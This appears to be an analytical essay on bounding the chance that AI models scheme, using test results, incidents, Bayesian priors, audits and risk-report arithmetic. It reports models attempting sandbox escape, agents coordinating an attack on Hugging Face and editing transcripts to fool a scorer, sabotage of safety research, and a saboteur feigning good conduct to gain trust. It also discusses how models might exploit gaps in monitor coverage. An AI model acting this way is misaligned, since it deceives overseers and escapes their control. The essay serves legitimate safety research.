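Anthropic later tested eight of its models in three simulated scenarios. The first is a capture-the-flag exercise in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information, but cannot do so within the permitted scope. The second is a set of coding tasks that a model cannot complete without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it works. The third is a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. The table gives the share of runs in which each model took a severely harmful action, tried to leave its sandbox, or attacked the simulated Hugging Face.

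| Model | Capture the flag | Sandbox | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21 percent | 56 percent | 0 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27 percent | 70 percent | 0 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22 percent | 48 percent | 0 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39 percent | 35 percent | 0 percent |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82 percent | 59 percent | 0 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12 percent | 26 percent | 0 percent |
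| Claude Opus 5 | 31 percent | 15 percent | 0 percent |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33 percent | 0 percent | 0 percent |

Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox but did something severely harmful in a third of the capture-the-flag runs. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from the absolute rates, because the AI system that ran the scenarios was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the company doesn't know how often similar conditions arise in ordinary use.

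Small changes within a scenario can matter as much. In one of the real incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target. Anthropic replayed parts of that run, and the model acted against the company's site in about 69 percent of the replays. Adding evidence that the company was real left the rate almost unchanged, at 67 percent. A notice that access was not permitted reduced it to 23 percent, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7 therefore has no single rate of attacking real companies that a developer could quote in a safety case.

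### When a thousand runs amount to one

The Hugging Face incident involved the most agents but provides the least statistical information per agent. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI meant to isolate them, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

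This is a failure rate of 58 percent if we divide by the 1,200 agents that exchanged messages, or 2.3 percent if we divide by 30,000, an invented number within METR's range for how many agents OpenAI launched. Neither figure is the probability that an agent would attack Hugging Face on its own, because the agents influenced each other. One agent started the message board that the attackers used. Another became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received assignments traceable to this coordinator.

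Statisticians who run surveys have a rough formula for how much information such related cases contain. If ρ is the correlation between any two runs (zero if they are independent, one if they always turn out the same way), then n runs are worth about as much as this number of independent ones:

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If the correlation between runs were 0.01, the 1,200 runs would be equivalent to about 92 independent ones. At 0.1 they would be equivalent to about 10, and at 0.5 to about two. The actual correlation is unknown, but these agents read the same messages and many took assignments from the same coordinator. The incident was close to a single trial of whether agents will mount an attack once they can talk to each other.

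The runs behind the smaller counts were also not independent. During AISI's 122 runs, one agent left accounts and other material for agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Wilson's method assumes independent runs, so the interval of 4.5 to 14.4 percent is too narrow. Anthropic's four runs against one company all went wrong because the fictional target happened to share that company's name.

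A single run can also make a model look better than it is. An internal research model at Anthropic stopped its attack after identifying its target as real, which Anthropic at first took as a hopeful sign. But when Anthropic restarted the model from that point many times, it stopped in only about 5.5 percent of the runs.

METR's investigation also shows that anyone who counts failures from transcripts may be relying on records that the agents have edited. The Hugging Face agents expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts, and they looked for ways to alter them. METR found small alterations in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. The agents were trying to get a passing grade and to hide how they were getting it. This is arguably scheming in the broad sense that Balesni and colleagues use, although it isn't the long-term pursuit of power that Carlsmith has in mind.

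### Evaluation awareness

A model's behaviour in a test may depend on whether it recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Covert actions became more frequent when OpenAI and Apollo removed remarks about being tested from the models' written reasoning, and rarer when they inserted such remarks. The training against scheming had also made the models more aware of tests, so some of the fall from 13 to 0.4 percent may be due to this awareness. Ordinary training to improve the models' abilities also increased awareness, which suggests that the problem will grow.

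The size of the error depends on how many tests the model recognises. If a model recognised 80 percent of its tests and behaved perfectly in those, but misbehaved in five percent of the rest, testers would measure a failure rate of one percent. The rate in real use would be five percent if the model never mistook a user for a tester. If the hypothetical developer's model passed 299 runs but recognised 80 percent of them as tests, only about 60 runs would be informative, and the upper bound would be 4.9 percent instead of one percent.

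Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research* reports that Mythos Preview sabotaged AI safety research in 7 percent of the cases in which it had to continue work already under way, and that the other Claude models tested did so in zero to four percent. AISI's researchers warned that evaluation awareness might be affecting the result, so the true rates could be higher. In most of the cases where Mythos Preview sabotaged the research, its reasoning did not match what it then did, so testers cannot count on the reasoning to show whether a model suspects a test. In the system card for Astra, OpenAI stresses the need for ways to audit alignment beyond examining a model's written reasoning.

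In Anthropic's measurements from September 2026, by contrast, models in capture-the-flag simulations took severely harmful actions only in runs where they had said that the situation was fake in some way. In about three quarters of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it accepted that the systems were real but treated the people it dealt with as bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did less harm partly because they were less likely to conclude that they were in a simulation.

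Models can also mistake a real situation for a test. Anthropic showed its models the transcripts of two of the real incidents and asked whether the systems involved were real. Mythos 5.1 identified them as real about 65 percent of the time for one incident and 79 percent for the other. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 did so at most 22 percent of the time.

A measured rate may be too low if a model behaves well when it suspects a test, or too high if it becomes reckless when it thinks nothing is real. A developer cannot correct for both with a standard safety margin. Asking the model what it believes does not reliably show which error applies. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, but when Anthropic edited its transcript to make this less plausible, the model acknowledged the greater risk of real harm and mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

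### Counting models instead of runs

All these figures describe how models behave, but the claim "below one percent chance of scheming" is about whether a model is a schemer. The obvious way to support that claim with a frequency would be to count how many other models were schemers. Those models would form the reference class, the set of comparable past cases from which we take a frequency. If 299 comparable models had all turned out not to be schemers, the developer could claim with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one percent of such models are schemers.

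Far too few frontier models exist to provide a sample of 299. Anthropic compared 11 of its own models, from the Claude 4 series to Mythos 5.1, in its study of how models reason their way around evidence. If someone could certify that none of the 11 was a schemer, the upper bound would be about 24 percent. Adding 11 models from each of two other developers, also certified, would lower it to about 9 percent. If companies released 20 frontier models a year, as in the earlier invented example, it would take 15 years to reach 299.

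The models are also not independent, because developers train them in similar ways. Under the survey formula, any number of models with correlation ρ provides at most as much evidence as 1 ÷ ρ independent models. With a correlation of 0.05, that limit is 20 models, so the upper bound could never fall below about 14 percent. The developer could reach the equivalent of 299 independent models only if the correlation were below about 0.003, which is hard to believe of models from the same few companies.

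However, the models differ enough that a predecessor's good results guarantee little. Nobody who had seen only the capture-the-flag results for Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 would have predicted 82 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practised on tasks that rewarded it for accepting that it could not succeed. Anthropic chose the other version, which did slightly worse in alignment tests, but within the normal variation, and which its employees found more usable. It now considers leaving out the practice tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

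A more basic obstacle is that nobody can confirm that a past model was not a schemer. Testers might catch a model scheming, but a model that behaved well until its developer retired it may never have had a good opportunity to misbehave. The reference class can therefore include confirmed schemers, but none of the 299 confirmed non-schemers the developer would need.

### Evidence from incidents and long use

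One objection is that this standard is too strict, because years of use must provide some evidence. A widely used model that was scheming would have to stay hidden through an enormous number of conversations and tasks, and judge correctly when nobody was watching. Anthropic's results show that current models often misjudge their situation. In the four incidents, Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. This is fairly good evidence against clumsy scheming that would show up whenever a model got the chance.

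The more likely a schemer would have been to be exposed, the more a clean record should reassure us. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the developer puts the chance of scheming at 10 percent before release. If a schemer would have a 50 percent chance of being exposed within a year, a clean year lowers the chance of scheming to 5.3 percent. If a schemer would have only a 10 percent chance of being exposed, a clean year lowers it to 9.1 percent. To get below 1 percent after a clean year, the developer would have to show that a schemer had at least a 91 percent chance of being exposed, which is hard to argue for a model that could wait years for the right moment.

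Better incident reporting would make failure rates more useful. METR has documented dozens of further incidents across all the major AI companies. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such cases systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. If companies also logged how many runs each model completed, with which safeguards and with what opportunities to misbehave, regulators could calculate failure rates that were comparable across companies. They could also check, for example, whether the improvement from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 in simulations also appeared in real use.

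Incidents also reveal situations that testers had not thought of. Anthropic's pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment as severe as it later found, and it has since added scenarios based on the incidents to its standard tests. But incident logs can only contain failures that someone notices. Anthropic initially reached two of the three organisations that its models had broken into, and neither had detected the intrusion.

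## Estimating the probability that one model is scheming

The hypothetical developer cannot get its one percent figure by counting how many comparable models were schemers. It can instead start with a judgement of how likely training is to produce a schemer, then revise that judgement based on its test results. Probability theory determines the size of each revision, but the developer has to rely on experts and experiments for the starting judgement and for an estimate of how good the tests are. There is little published evidence on either.

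### Odds and likelihood ratios

The arithmetic is easiest in odds. If a model has a 10 percent chance of being a schemer, the odds are 1 to 9: one chance that it is for every nine that it isn't. Bayes' rule gives the new odds once some evidence has come in:

new odds of scheming = prior odds × P(evidence, if the model is a schemer) ÷ P(evidence, if it isn't)

The prior odds are the odds of one hypothesis against its rival before considering the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true.

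Suppose the evidence comes from an audit, a systematic search for hidden or unintended behaviour. The audit never flags an aligned model, but it fails to flag 20 percent of schemers (its miss rate). A clean result is then five times as probable from an aligned model as from a schemer, so it cuts the odds of scheming to a fifth. Odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 45, a probability of 2.2 percent.

False alarms would change this result very little. If the audit also flagged 10 percent of aligned models, a clean result would leave a 2.4 percent chance of scheming. False alarms matter more when the audit flags the model. The chance of scheming would then be 47 percent, and the developer might be tempted to adjust the model and audit it again until it passed. The original miss rate would not apply to the adjusted model, because it might have learned only to pass the audit.

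### Where the starting figure comes from

Carlsmith's 25 percent is the best-known prior. It applies to a future model that is somewhat better than humans, makes plans in pursuit of goals, and understands that it is in training. He assumes that developers use the standard training methods of 2023, teaching the model first to predict text and then from human ratings on long, realistic tasks. He also assumes that they cannot reliably read its thoughts from its internal workings.

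Carlsmith's main argument for scheming is that many different goals would lead to it. If performing well in training helps a model gain power later, then a model with almost any long-term goal has a reason to perform well. Far fewer goals would make a model perform well without scheming, so training might easily produce a schemer. But Carlsmith argues that performing well in training may not protect a model's goals, since training could change them anyway. A schemer also has to spend effort on plotting that it could have spent on the task, and training tends to remove such waste. He thinks developers could lower the risk fairly simply, for example by training on shorter tasks.

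The 25 percent applies only if the model has the abilities he describes. A developer that thought its model had a hypothetical 40 percent chance of having them would start from a 10 percent probability of scheming.

Greenblatt also gave 25 percent in January 2025, for the first AIs able to replace top human experts. He thinks the danger depends heavily on how well a model can work through complex plans without writing them down in readable form. In 2026 he published lower figures for weaker systems. In a draft from October 2024, he had estimated about 4 percent for an AI that would speed up the work of AI researchers threefold. He also tried to reconstruct what he would have said in 2024 about a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, and arrived at about 2 percent. He thinks that model speeds up the same work by a factor of perhaps 1.6.

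The essay *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* gives a 15 percent probability of scheming for the first AIs able to speed up alignment research tenfold. The estimate would have been about 25 percent in 2022, but it fell because of models such as DeepSeek R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. R1 has extensive knowledge of how companies train AI, can reason for many steps and sometimes cheats, but its written reasoning in ordinary training contains no sign of scheming.

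The essay offers several explanations. Models learn most of what they know from human writing, in which someone who works hard at a mathematics problem is rarely plotting anything. Later training by trial and error adds only a few megabytes of information, nearly all of it about how to solve problems better. And because the model isn't given the exact grading criteria, it learns faster by getting better at the task than by predicting how the grader will score its answers.

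A commenter objected that one experimental OpenAI model did reason at great length, in many environments, about how it would be graded. The author replied that those environments had nudged the model towards this. The two also disagreed about whether models' reasoning will stay readable, which matters because reasoning that shows no sign of scheming is reassuring only if people can understand it.

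| Source | Probability of scheming | System |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2023 | about 25 percent | A planning, self-aware model somewhat better than humans, with standard training |
| Greenblatt, January 2025 | about 25 percent | The first AIs able to replace top human experts |
| *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* | about 15 percent, allowing for countermeasures | The first AIs able to speed up alignment research tenfold |
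| Greenblatt, draft of October 2024 | about 4 percent | AIs that speed up AI researchers' work threefold |
| Greenblatt, looking back in 2026 | about 2 percent | A model as capable as Mythos Preview |

None of these estimates is for the models that companies were releasing at the end of 2026, although the last comes close. All are personal judgements rather than figures derived from data. Greenblatt gave both the lowest figure and one of the two highest, so much of the spread comes from differences in the systems' capability rather than disagreement between people. A developer who wants to use one of these estimates as a prior therefore has to say which of the systems its own model most resembles.

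### What a clean audit would have to show

A probability of 1 percent means odds of 1 to 99. To get there from a 10 percent prior, the developer needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 11. From a 25 percent prior, or odds of 1 to 3, it needs a ratio of 33, so its audit can miss at most about 3 percent of schemers.

The developer can measure the miss rate by trying the audit on model organisms, which are models that researchers have trained to be misaligned. The formula for test runs without a failure also works for audits without a miss. To show with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below 3 percent, the audit would have to catch all of 98 model organisms. If it missed one, it would have to catch 154 out of 155.

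| Prior probability of scheming | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 1 percent | Highest permissible miss rate | Model organisms needed, all caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 33 | 3 percent | 98 |
| 15 percent | 17 | 6 percent | 51 |
| 10 percent | 11 | 9 percent | 32 |
| 4 percent | 4 | 24 percent | 11 |
| 2 percent | 2 | 49 percent | 5 |

A best estimate would need fewer model organisms than an upper bound. Someone who at first considers every miss rate equally plausible, and then sees the audit catch 31 model organisms out of 31, should put the chance that it misses the next one at 1 in 33. If the audit then finds no scheming in the model being assessed, that miss rate would lower a 25 percent prior probability of scheming to 1 percent.

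The prior greatly affects how much testing is required. If the developer persuades a regulator to accept a prior of 4 percent instead of 25 percent, it needs 11 model organisms instead of 98. Arguing for a lower prior takes much less work than testing more model organisms, so a regulator would have to examine the argument for the prior at least as closely as the audit.

### Two audits that miss the same schemers

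A second clean audit lowers the probability of scheming only if it could have caught schemers that the first one missed. Suppose each audit misses 20 percent of schemers. If the misses are independent, only 4 percent of schemers escape both audits, and two clean results reduce a 10 percent prior to 0.4 percent. But if the same schemers escape both, the probability stays at 2.2 percent, the same as after the first clean result.

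The truth probably lies in between, because some schemers are better at hiding than others. When Greenblatt made his 4 percent estimate, he expected about two thirds of any schemers at that level to be clumsy, with plans that didn't make much sense, and one third to be fairly competent. Suppose an audit misses 5 percent of the clumsy schemers and 50 percent of the competent ones (both numbers are invented). It then misses 20 percent of schemers overall. Most of those it misses are competent, so a second audit of the same quality misses 42.5 percent of them. Together the two audits miss 8.5 percent of schemers, more than twice the 4 percent they would miss if they were independent. If a model passes both, a 10 percent prior falls to 0.9 percent.

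The developer's claim would then still hold, but only narrowly. From the same prior, it holds as long as the second audit catches at least 55 percent of the schemers that the first missed. The safest way to check this is to run both audits on the same model organisms and count how many escape both. If at least one audit catches each of 32 model organisms, the developer has its likelihood ratio of 11 without assuming anything about independence.

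### What auditing experiments have found

Researchers have tested audits with blind games, in which one team trains a model to misbehave and another tries to discover how. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in its grading and to hide this goal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the goal. In another 2025 game, run by Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could only send prompts and read the answers failed to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

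Human auditors can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore describes AI agents that do the auditing. On the model from the Marks game, a single agent found the hidden goal in 13 percent of attempts. Anthropic raised the rate to 42 percent by running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings. That is about the chance that at least one of four independent attempts would succeed. The agents tended to fixate on their early guesses, which may be one reason why extra agents helped so little. A different agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations at once, found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read through its results.

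Sheshadri and colleagues tested far more models, giving each of 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They then trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every attempt with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right. The agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, in which a second model wrote many different openings for the model under investigation to continue, raised this to 58 percent.

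The results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. With the best tool, the agent identified the behaviour more than 80 percent of the time in models that had learned it from documents describing it. Its average success rate was 22 percent for models that had learned from examples of the behaviour and then received the more effective of two kinds of training not to confess. For these models, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

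These results are mixed for a developer that hopes to combine audits. All the tools failed on the hardest models, but on other models they sometimes failed on different behaviours. When the agent could read summaries of test conversations from a tool called Petri, it identified models that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 without the summaries. But it identified models that secretly put animal welfare first in only 37 attempts, down from 60, because it relied on the summaries and explored less on its own.

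*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., January 2026) reports the experiment closest to a real audit. The researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts per model. Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to study the results without knowing which model was which. He classified all five correctly and put the probability that each saboteur was one above 97 percent.

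The automated agent alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its transcripts contained clear sabotage and explicit statements of intent by the other two, but this evidence was lost when the agent summarised thousands of transcripts. Bowman found it by reading the most suspicious ones himself. In one transcript, a saboteur refused an unauthorised request and behaved impeccably, but its private reasoning showed it had considered that the request might be a test and that refusing might earn it trust for later sabotage. Without that reasoning, the transcript would have counted in the model's favour.

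The next table shows how much a clean audit would lower the probability of scheming if audits missed natural schemers as often as they missed these models. It counts every result other than a detection as a miss and ignores false alarms.

| Experiment | Share missed | A 10 percent prior falls to |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues, four human teams | 25 percent | 2.7 percent |
| Anthropic, one agent on the same model | 87 percent | 8.8 percent |
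| Anthropic, pooled agents on the same model | 58 percent | 6.1 percent |
| Anthropic, ten planted behaviours | 30 percent | 3.2 percent |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | 42 percent | 4.5 percent |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, hardest group | 78 percent | 8.0 percent |
| Treutlein and colleagues, agent alone | 67 percent | 6.9 percent |
| Treutlein and colleagues, agent and human | 0 percent | 0 percent |

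The zero in the last row comes from only three saboteurs. With 95 percent confidence, the miss rate could be as high as 63 percent, which would lower a 10 percent prior only to 6.6 percent. The other rows are rough too, because most of the games asked the auditor to name the planted behaviour, which is harder than noticing that something is wrong with a model. But the auditor also knew that there was something to find, which an auditor of a real model wouldn't know.

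### Planted and natural misalignment

These miss rates are useful to the developer only if a schemer that arose by accident would be about as hard to catch as a model organism. There are good reasons to think it would be harder to catch. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model briefly on one narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of its internal workings. Misalignment that developed over all of training might be spread more widely. Treutlein and colleagues did not train their saboteurs to hide, and they suggest trying subtler sabotage, deliberate concealment and evaluation awareness next.

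Model organisms could also be harder to detect than natural schemers in some respects. Researchers trained the 56 models specifically to resist questioning, which a natural schemer might never have practised. Auditing agents have also found behaviour that nobody planted. Anthropic reports that one found a tendency in Claude 4 to drift into a state of "spiritual bliss". Such findings show that the tools can detect natural behaviour, but not how often they miss it, because nobody knows how much natural misbehaviour they overlooked. Mythos 5 gives some reason for concern, because its misalignment turned out to be worse than Anthropic's audits had indicated before release.

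Greenblatt wrote in 2026 that he had expected researchers to have better model organisms of scheming by then. Building more of the existing kind would not help much. If the developer believes there is a one in five chance that natural schemers would always escape its audit, its estimated miss rate is at least 20 percent, no matter how many model organisms the audit catches. A clean result could then lower a 25 percent prior to no less than 6.3 percent. The 98 model organisms would also have to be different enough to count separately. The 56 models of Sheshadri and colleagues share 14 behaviours and one underlying model, so they provide less information than 56 independent models would.

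### Greenblatt's doubt that the evidence will suffice

Greenblatt considers three kinds of evidence a developer could have about whether an AI that can replace top experts is scheming: whether the model reasons in readable form, the results of model organism experiments, and the model's own behaviour. If all three looked very favourable, which he thought about 15 percent likely, he could imagine lowering his estimate to around 3 percent. From a prior of 25 percent, that drop implies a likelihood ratio of about 11.

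By Greenblatt's count, it would still leave the risk at about 13 times the 0.25 percent that he regards as roughly acceptable for a company's total existential risk. Further evidence against scheming could close the gap, or the developer could argue that its safeguards would hold even against a schemer. Greenblatt finds the second approach promising but gives a 40 percent chance that no company could use it to achieve a tenfold reduction without falling hopelessly behind its competitors. He gives a 25 percent chance that even a fourfold reduction is out of reach, and a fourfold reduction would still leave the risk at three times the target.

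He also distinguishes between a model being safe and its developer being able to show that it is. Even if there is an 80 percent chance that a model isn't scheming, the chance that its developer can prove this may be lower, because a schemer and an aligned model may produce much the same evidence.

One reply is to start from a lower prior. The same favourable evidence would reduce a 10 percent prior to about 1 percent, a 4 percent prior to 0.4 percent and a 2 percent prior to 0.2 percent, which is below Greenblatt's target. But Greenblatt argued that even colleagues two to four times as optimistic as he is would not expect to rule out scheming with confidence. The arithmetic is consistent with his argument, since the corresponding priors of 12.5 and 6.3 percent would fall only to 1.3 and 0.6 percent. The priors of 2 and 4 percent would fall further, but they are his figures for weaker systems,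 and they are a poor guide to the probability for an AI that can replace top experts.

A developer that starts lower should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* gives an estimate of 15 percent, which already reflects the good behaviour of R1 and similar models and allows for countermeasures. If a developer adopted that estimate and then lowered it because its own model's reasoning looked innocent, or because it had trained the model against scheming, some of the reduction would be unjustified.

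Another reply is that current models are more reassuring than Greenblatt allows. In a 2026 exchange with him, another researcher argued that many people once expected models as capable as today's to manipulate their training or systematically cover up their mistakes, and that they mostly don't. The R1 essay similarly argues that predictions from theory alone deserve less trust, because the first models that might plausibly have schemed had reasons not to scheme that earlier theorists had missed.

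Greenblatt agrees in part. He now thinks scheming is less likely before AI research is fully automated, mainly because he expects models to keep reasoning in readable text for longer. But he doesn't think the update should be large. Someone who gave scheming only a 2 percent chance at this level of capability already expected to see none, so by Bayes' rule they should learn little from seeing none. They should learn a great deal if they had given it 50 percent. Greenblatt also says he was wrong to think companies would easily train away obvious cheating before releasing a model. The agents in the Hugging Face attack altered some of their own transcripts, which is another reason to be cautious about the claim that models don't cover things up.

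I find Greenblatt's conclusion persuasive for the systems he has in mind, because the published audits fall far short of a likelihood ratio of 11, let alone another of 13. For a less capable model with a prior of a few percent, one good audit might bring the chance of scheming below one percent, and the dispute would then be about the prior.

### A bound from the most alarming plausible theory

The calculations so far average over the possibilities, so a dangerous one with a low probability contributes little to the result. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more cautious method. A program separate from the AI system would hold a collection of theories about how the world works and what counts as harm, and would update the probability of each theory as data came in. For each action the system proposed, the program would look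 for the plausible theory that predicts the most harm, and block the action if the predicted harm exceeded a limit.

Suppose a developer has only two theories about its model. On the first, the model is aligned and a certain action is harmless. On the second, the model is a schemer and the action has a 50 percent chance of causing harm. After one clean audit, the second theory has a probability of 2.2 percent, so the chance of harm averaged across both theories, weighted by their probabilities, is 1.1 percent. The cautious method would give 50 percent for as long as the second theory remained plausible.

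The program counts a theory as plausible, and keeps it in the collection, unless its probability falls below a set fraction of the combined probability of itself and all the more probable theories. Bengio and colleagues use a result that holds even when the data are not independent: with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the permitted chance of error, the evidence never reduces the probability of the true theory below δ times its prior. If the cut-off fraction is below δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the collection, and the actual chance of harm is no higher than the highest estimate from any theory in it.

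In the example, δ might be 5 percent. The lower of the two priors is 10 percent, so the cut-off must be below 0.5 percent. The schemer theory has a probability of 2.2 percent, so it remains. To eliminate it, the developer would need audits that together missed fewer than about 4.5 percent of schemers. The bound would then drop from 50 percent to zero.

A simpler version of the bound needs no cut-off. It is the largest product of a theory's current probability and the harm that theory predicts, divided by δ times the true theory's prior. Here that is 0.022 × 0.5 ÷ (0.05 × 0.1), or about 2.2, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can exceed 1.

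Both versions depend on the true theory being in the collection and having a prior probability above zero. The guarantee fails if nobody has thought of the way in which a model will actually cause harm. To choose the cut-off, the developer also needs to know roughly how large that prior is, which requires the same kind of judgement as Carlsmith's 25 percent.

The researchers tried the method on a simple game. In each round, an agent chose one of ten actions with unknown rewards, and a reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game. With a very low cut-off, the method blocked nearly every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little, while with a high cut-off it blocked very few and the agent often died. With cut-offs in between, it performed about as well as averaging over the theories. The game involved at most 1,024 theories, and Bengio and colleagues leave open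 how to do the calculation in realistic settings. An approximation might have weaknesses that a capable agent could learn to exploit.

They also discuss two theories that cannot be distinguished using data. One predicts when harm occurs, and the other predicts when the system records that harm has occurred. As long as the recording works, both make the same predictions, so the data never change their relative odds. The hypothetical developer has the same difficulty with "the model is aligned" and "the model behaves well until it is sure that nobody is checking". If both theories predict a clean result in every test, the likelihood ratio of each test is one, and a 10 percent prior is still 10 percent after a thousand tests.

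## Combining the parts and allowing for a mistaken argument

To get one figure for the risk from a model, a developer has to combine its bound on the model's failure rate, its credence that the model is scheming and its estimate of how much its monitors miss. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August sets out such a calculation for Claude Mythos 5 and for Model 2, a slightly more capable model that the company uses only internally. Anthropic states the parts in words such as "unlikely" and "low", so the numbers in the examples below are all invented.

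### Three kinds of misalignment

The risk is the catastrophic harm to expect from the models' misaligned computations after the safeguards have prevented what they can. Anthropic splits it into three terms: known misalignment, unknown pervasive misalignment and unknown context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in narrow conditions. Each term is a product:

P(the misalignment exists) × expected harm if it exists × share of that harm that the safeguards fail to prevent

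Much of the harm would be indirect, for example if a model poisoned its successor's training data. Anthropic's *Risk Report* for February 2026 gives the example of a model that makes a later global catastrophe 50 percent more likely. If the catastrophe would otherwise have a 20 percent chance, such a model adds 10 percentage points, which can serve as the measure of harm.

The table fills in all nine factors. The words in brackets are Anthropic's own ratings.

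| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Added chance of catastrophe without safeguards | Share not prevented | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 100 percent | 0.1 percent ("low") | 10 percent ("likely to be mitigated") | 0.01 percent |
| Unknown, pervasive | 2 percent ("very unlikely") | 10 percent | 40 percent ("somewhat likely to be mitigated") | 0.08 percent |
| Unknown, context-dependent | 20 percent | 1 percent ("low", for this factor and the chance together) | 10 percent ("likely to be mitigated") | 0.02 percent |

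The total is 0.11 percent. Nearly three quarters of it comes from unknown pervasive misalignment, which is the least likely kind but would do the most harm and is the hardest for the safeguards to stop. Making the safeguards twice as effective against the other two kinds would lower the total only to 0.095 percent. Halving the chance of unknown pervasive misalignment would lower it to 0.07 percent.

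In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz disputes the rating that matters most here. He thinks the company is unlikely to have guarded against pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about, because it has escaped detection. If 90 percent of that harm got past the safeguards instead of 40 percent, the total would almost double, to 0.21 percent.

The three terms cover only misalignment that arises by accident and does harm through one of the eight routes on Anthropic's list. Anthropic has to add the risk from other routes and from deliberately engineered misalignment. It rates the combined risk from the three terms as very low and the risk from engineered misalignment as low. Mowshowitz points out that the total must then be at least low, because a sum of risks is at least as large as its largest part.

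He also doubts that much can be learned about the unlisted routes from the eight listed ones. Anthropic designed its defences with these eight in mind, so its success against them is weak evidence of how it would handle a route it had not foreseen. Lewis and colleagues made a similar point about reactors when they wrote that no event tree can be complete.

### The claim that the others depend on

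Anthropic's first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate and restrain them. The evidence comes mainly from tests in which the models were bad at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, at disguising their actions and at choosing when to misbehave. The claim does not directly concern any of the nine factors, but, as Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

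For example, Anthropic bases its judgment that unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" on four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, its attempts to train misaligned models on purpose, the way it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. It considers each one enough to make such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". If the starting chance is 25 percent, or odds of 1 to 3, and each line of evidence halves the odds, the final odds are 1 to 48, or about 2 percent.

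But the good record of earlier models and the clean alignment tests are reassuring only if a misaligned model would have been detected. If models can hide their misalignment, only the other two lines of evidence count, and they put the odds of misalignment at 1 to 12, a probability of about 8 percent.

The effectiveness of the safeguards depends on the same claim. Anthropic argues that a model would need many attempts to do catastrophic harm, and that the company's monitors would probably detect at least one. One of these monitors reads a 25 percent sample of potentially impactful actions from the most common coding tools. If it flagged 80 percent of the harmful actions it read, it would have a 20 percent chance of detecting each attempt and an 11 percent chance of missing all of ten attempts.

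That calculation assumes that the model doesn't know where the gaps in the monitors' coverage are. Anthropic concedes that a model with enough awareness of its situation could in principle predict some of them. A model that acted only in those gaps could make a thousand attempts without being caught. Mowshowitz also reports that in two cases the monitors' second stage, which filters out false alarms, discarded most of the genuine alarms too.

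The next table shows the total if the claim about covert capabilities is false. The chance of unknown pervasive misalignment rises to 8 percent, and the chance of the context-dependent kind rises to 40 percent. In that case, the safeguards fail to prevent 50 percent of the harm from known misalignment, 90 percent from the pervasive kind and 60 percent from the context-dependent kind.

| Kind of misalignment | Risk if the models lack covert capabilities | Risk if they have them |
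|---|---|---|
| Known | 0.01 percent | 0.05 percent |
| Unknown, pervasive | 0.08 percent | 0.72 percent |
| Unknown, context-dependent | 0.02 percent | 0.24 percent |
| Total | 0.11 percent | 1.01 percent |

If the developer thinks the claim has a 10 percent chance of being false, the overall risk is 0.9 × 0.11% + 0.1 × 1.01%, or about 0.2 percent. Half of this risk comes from the case in which the claim is false. If the developer adjusted each factor for the doubt separately and then multiplied, it would get 0.16 percent, which is too low because the factors rise together if the claim is false.

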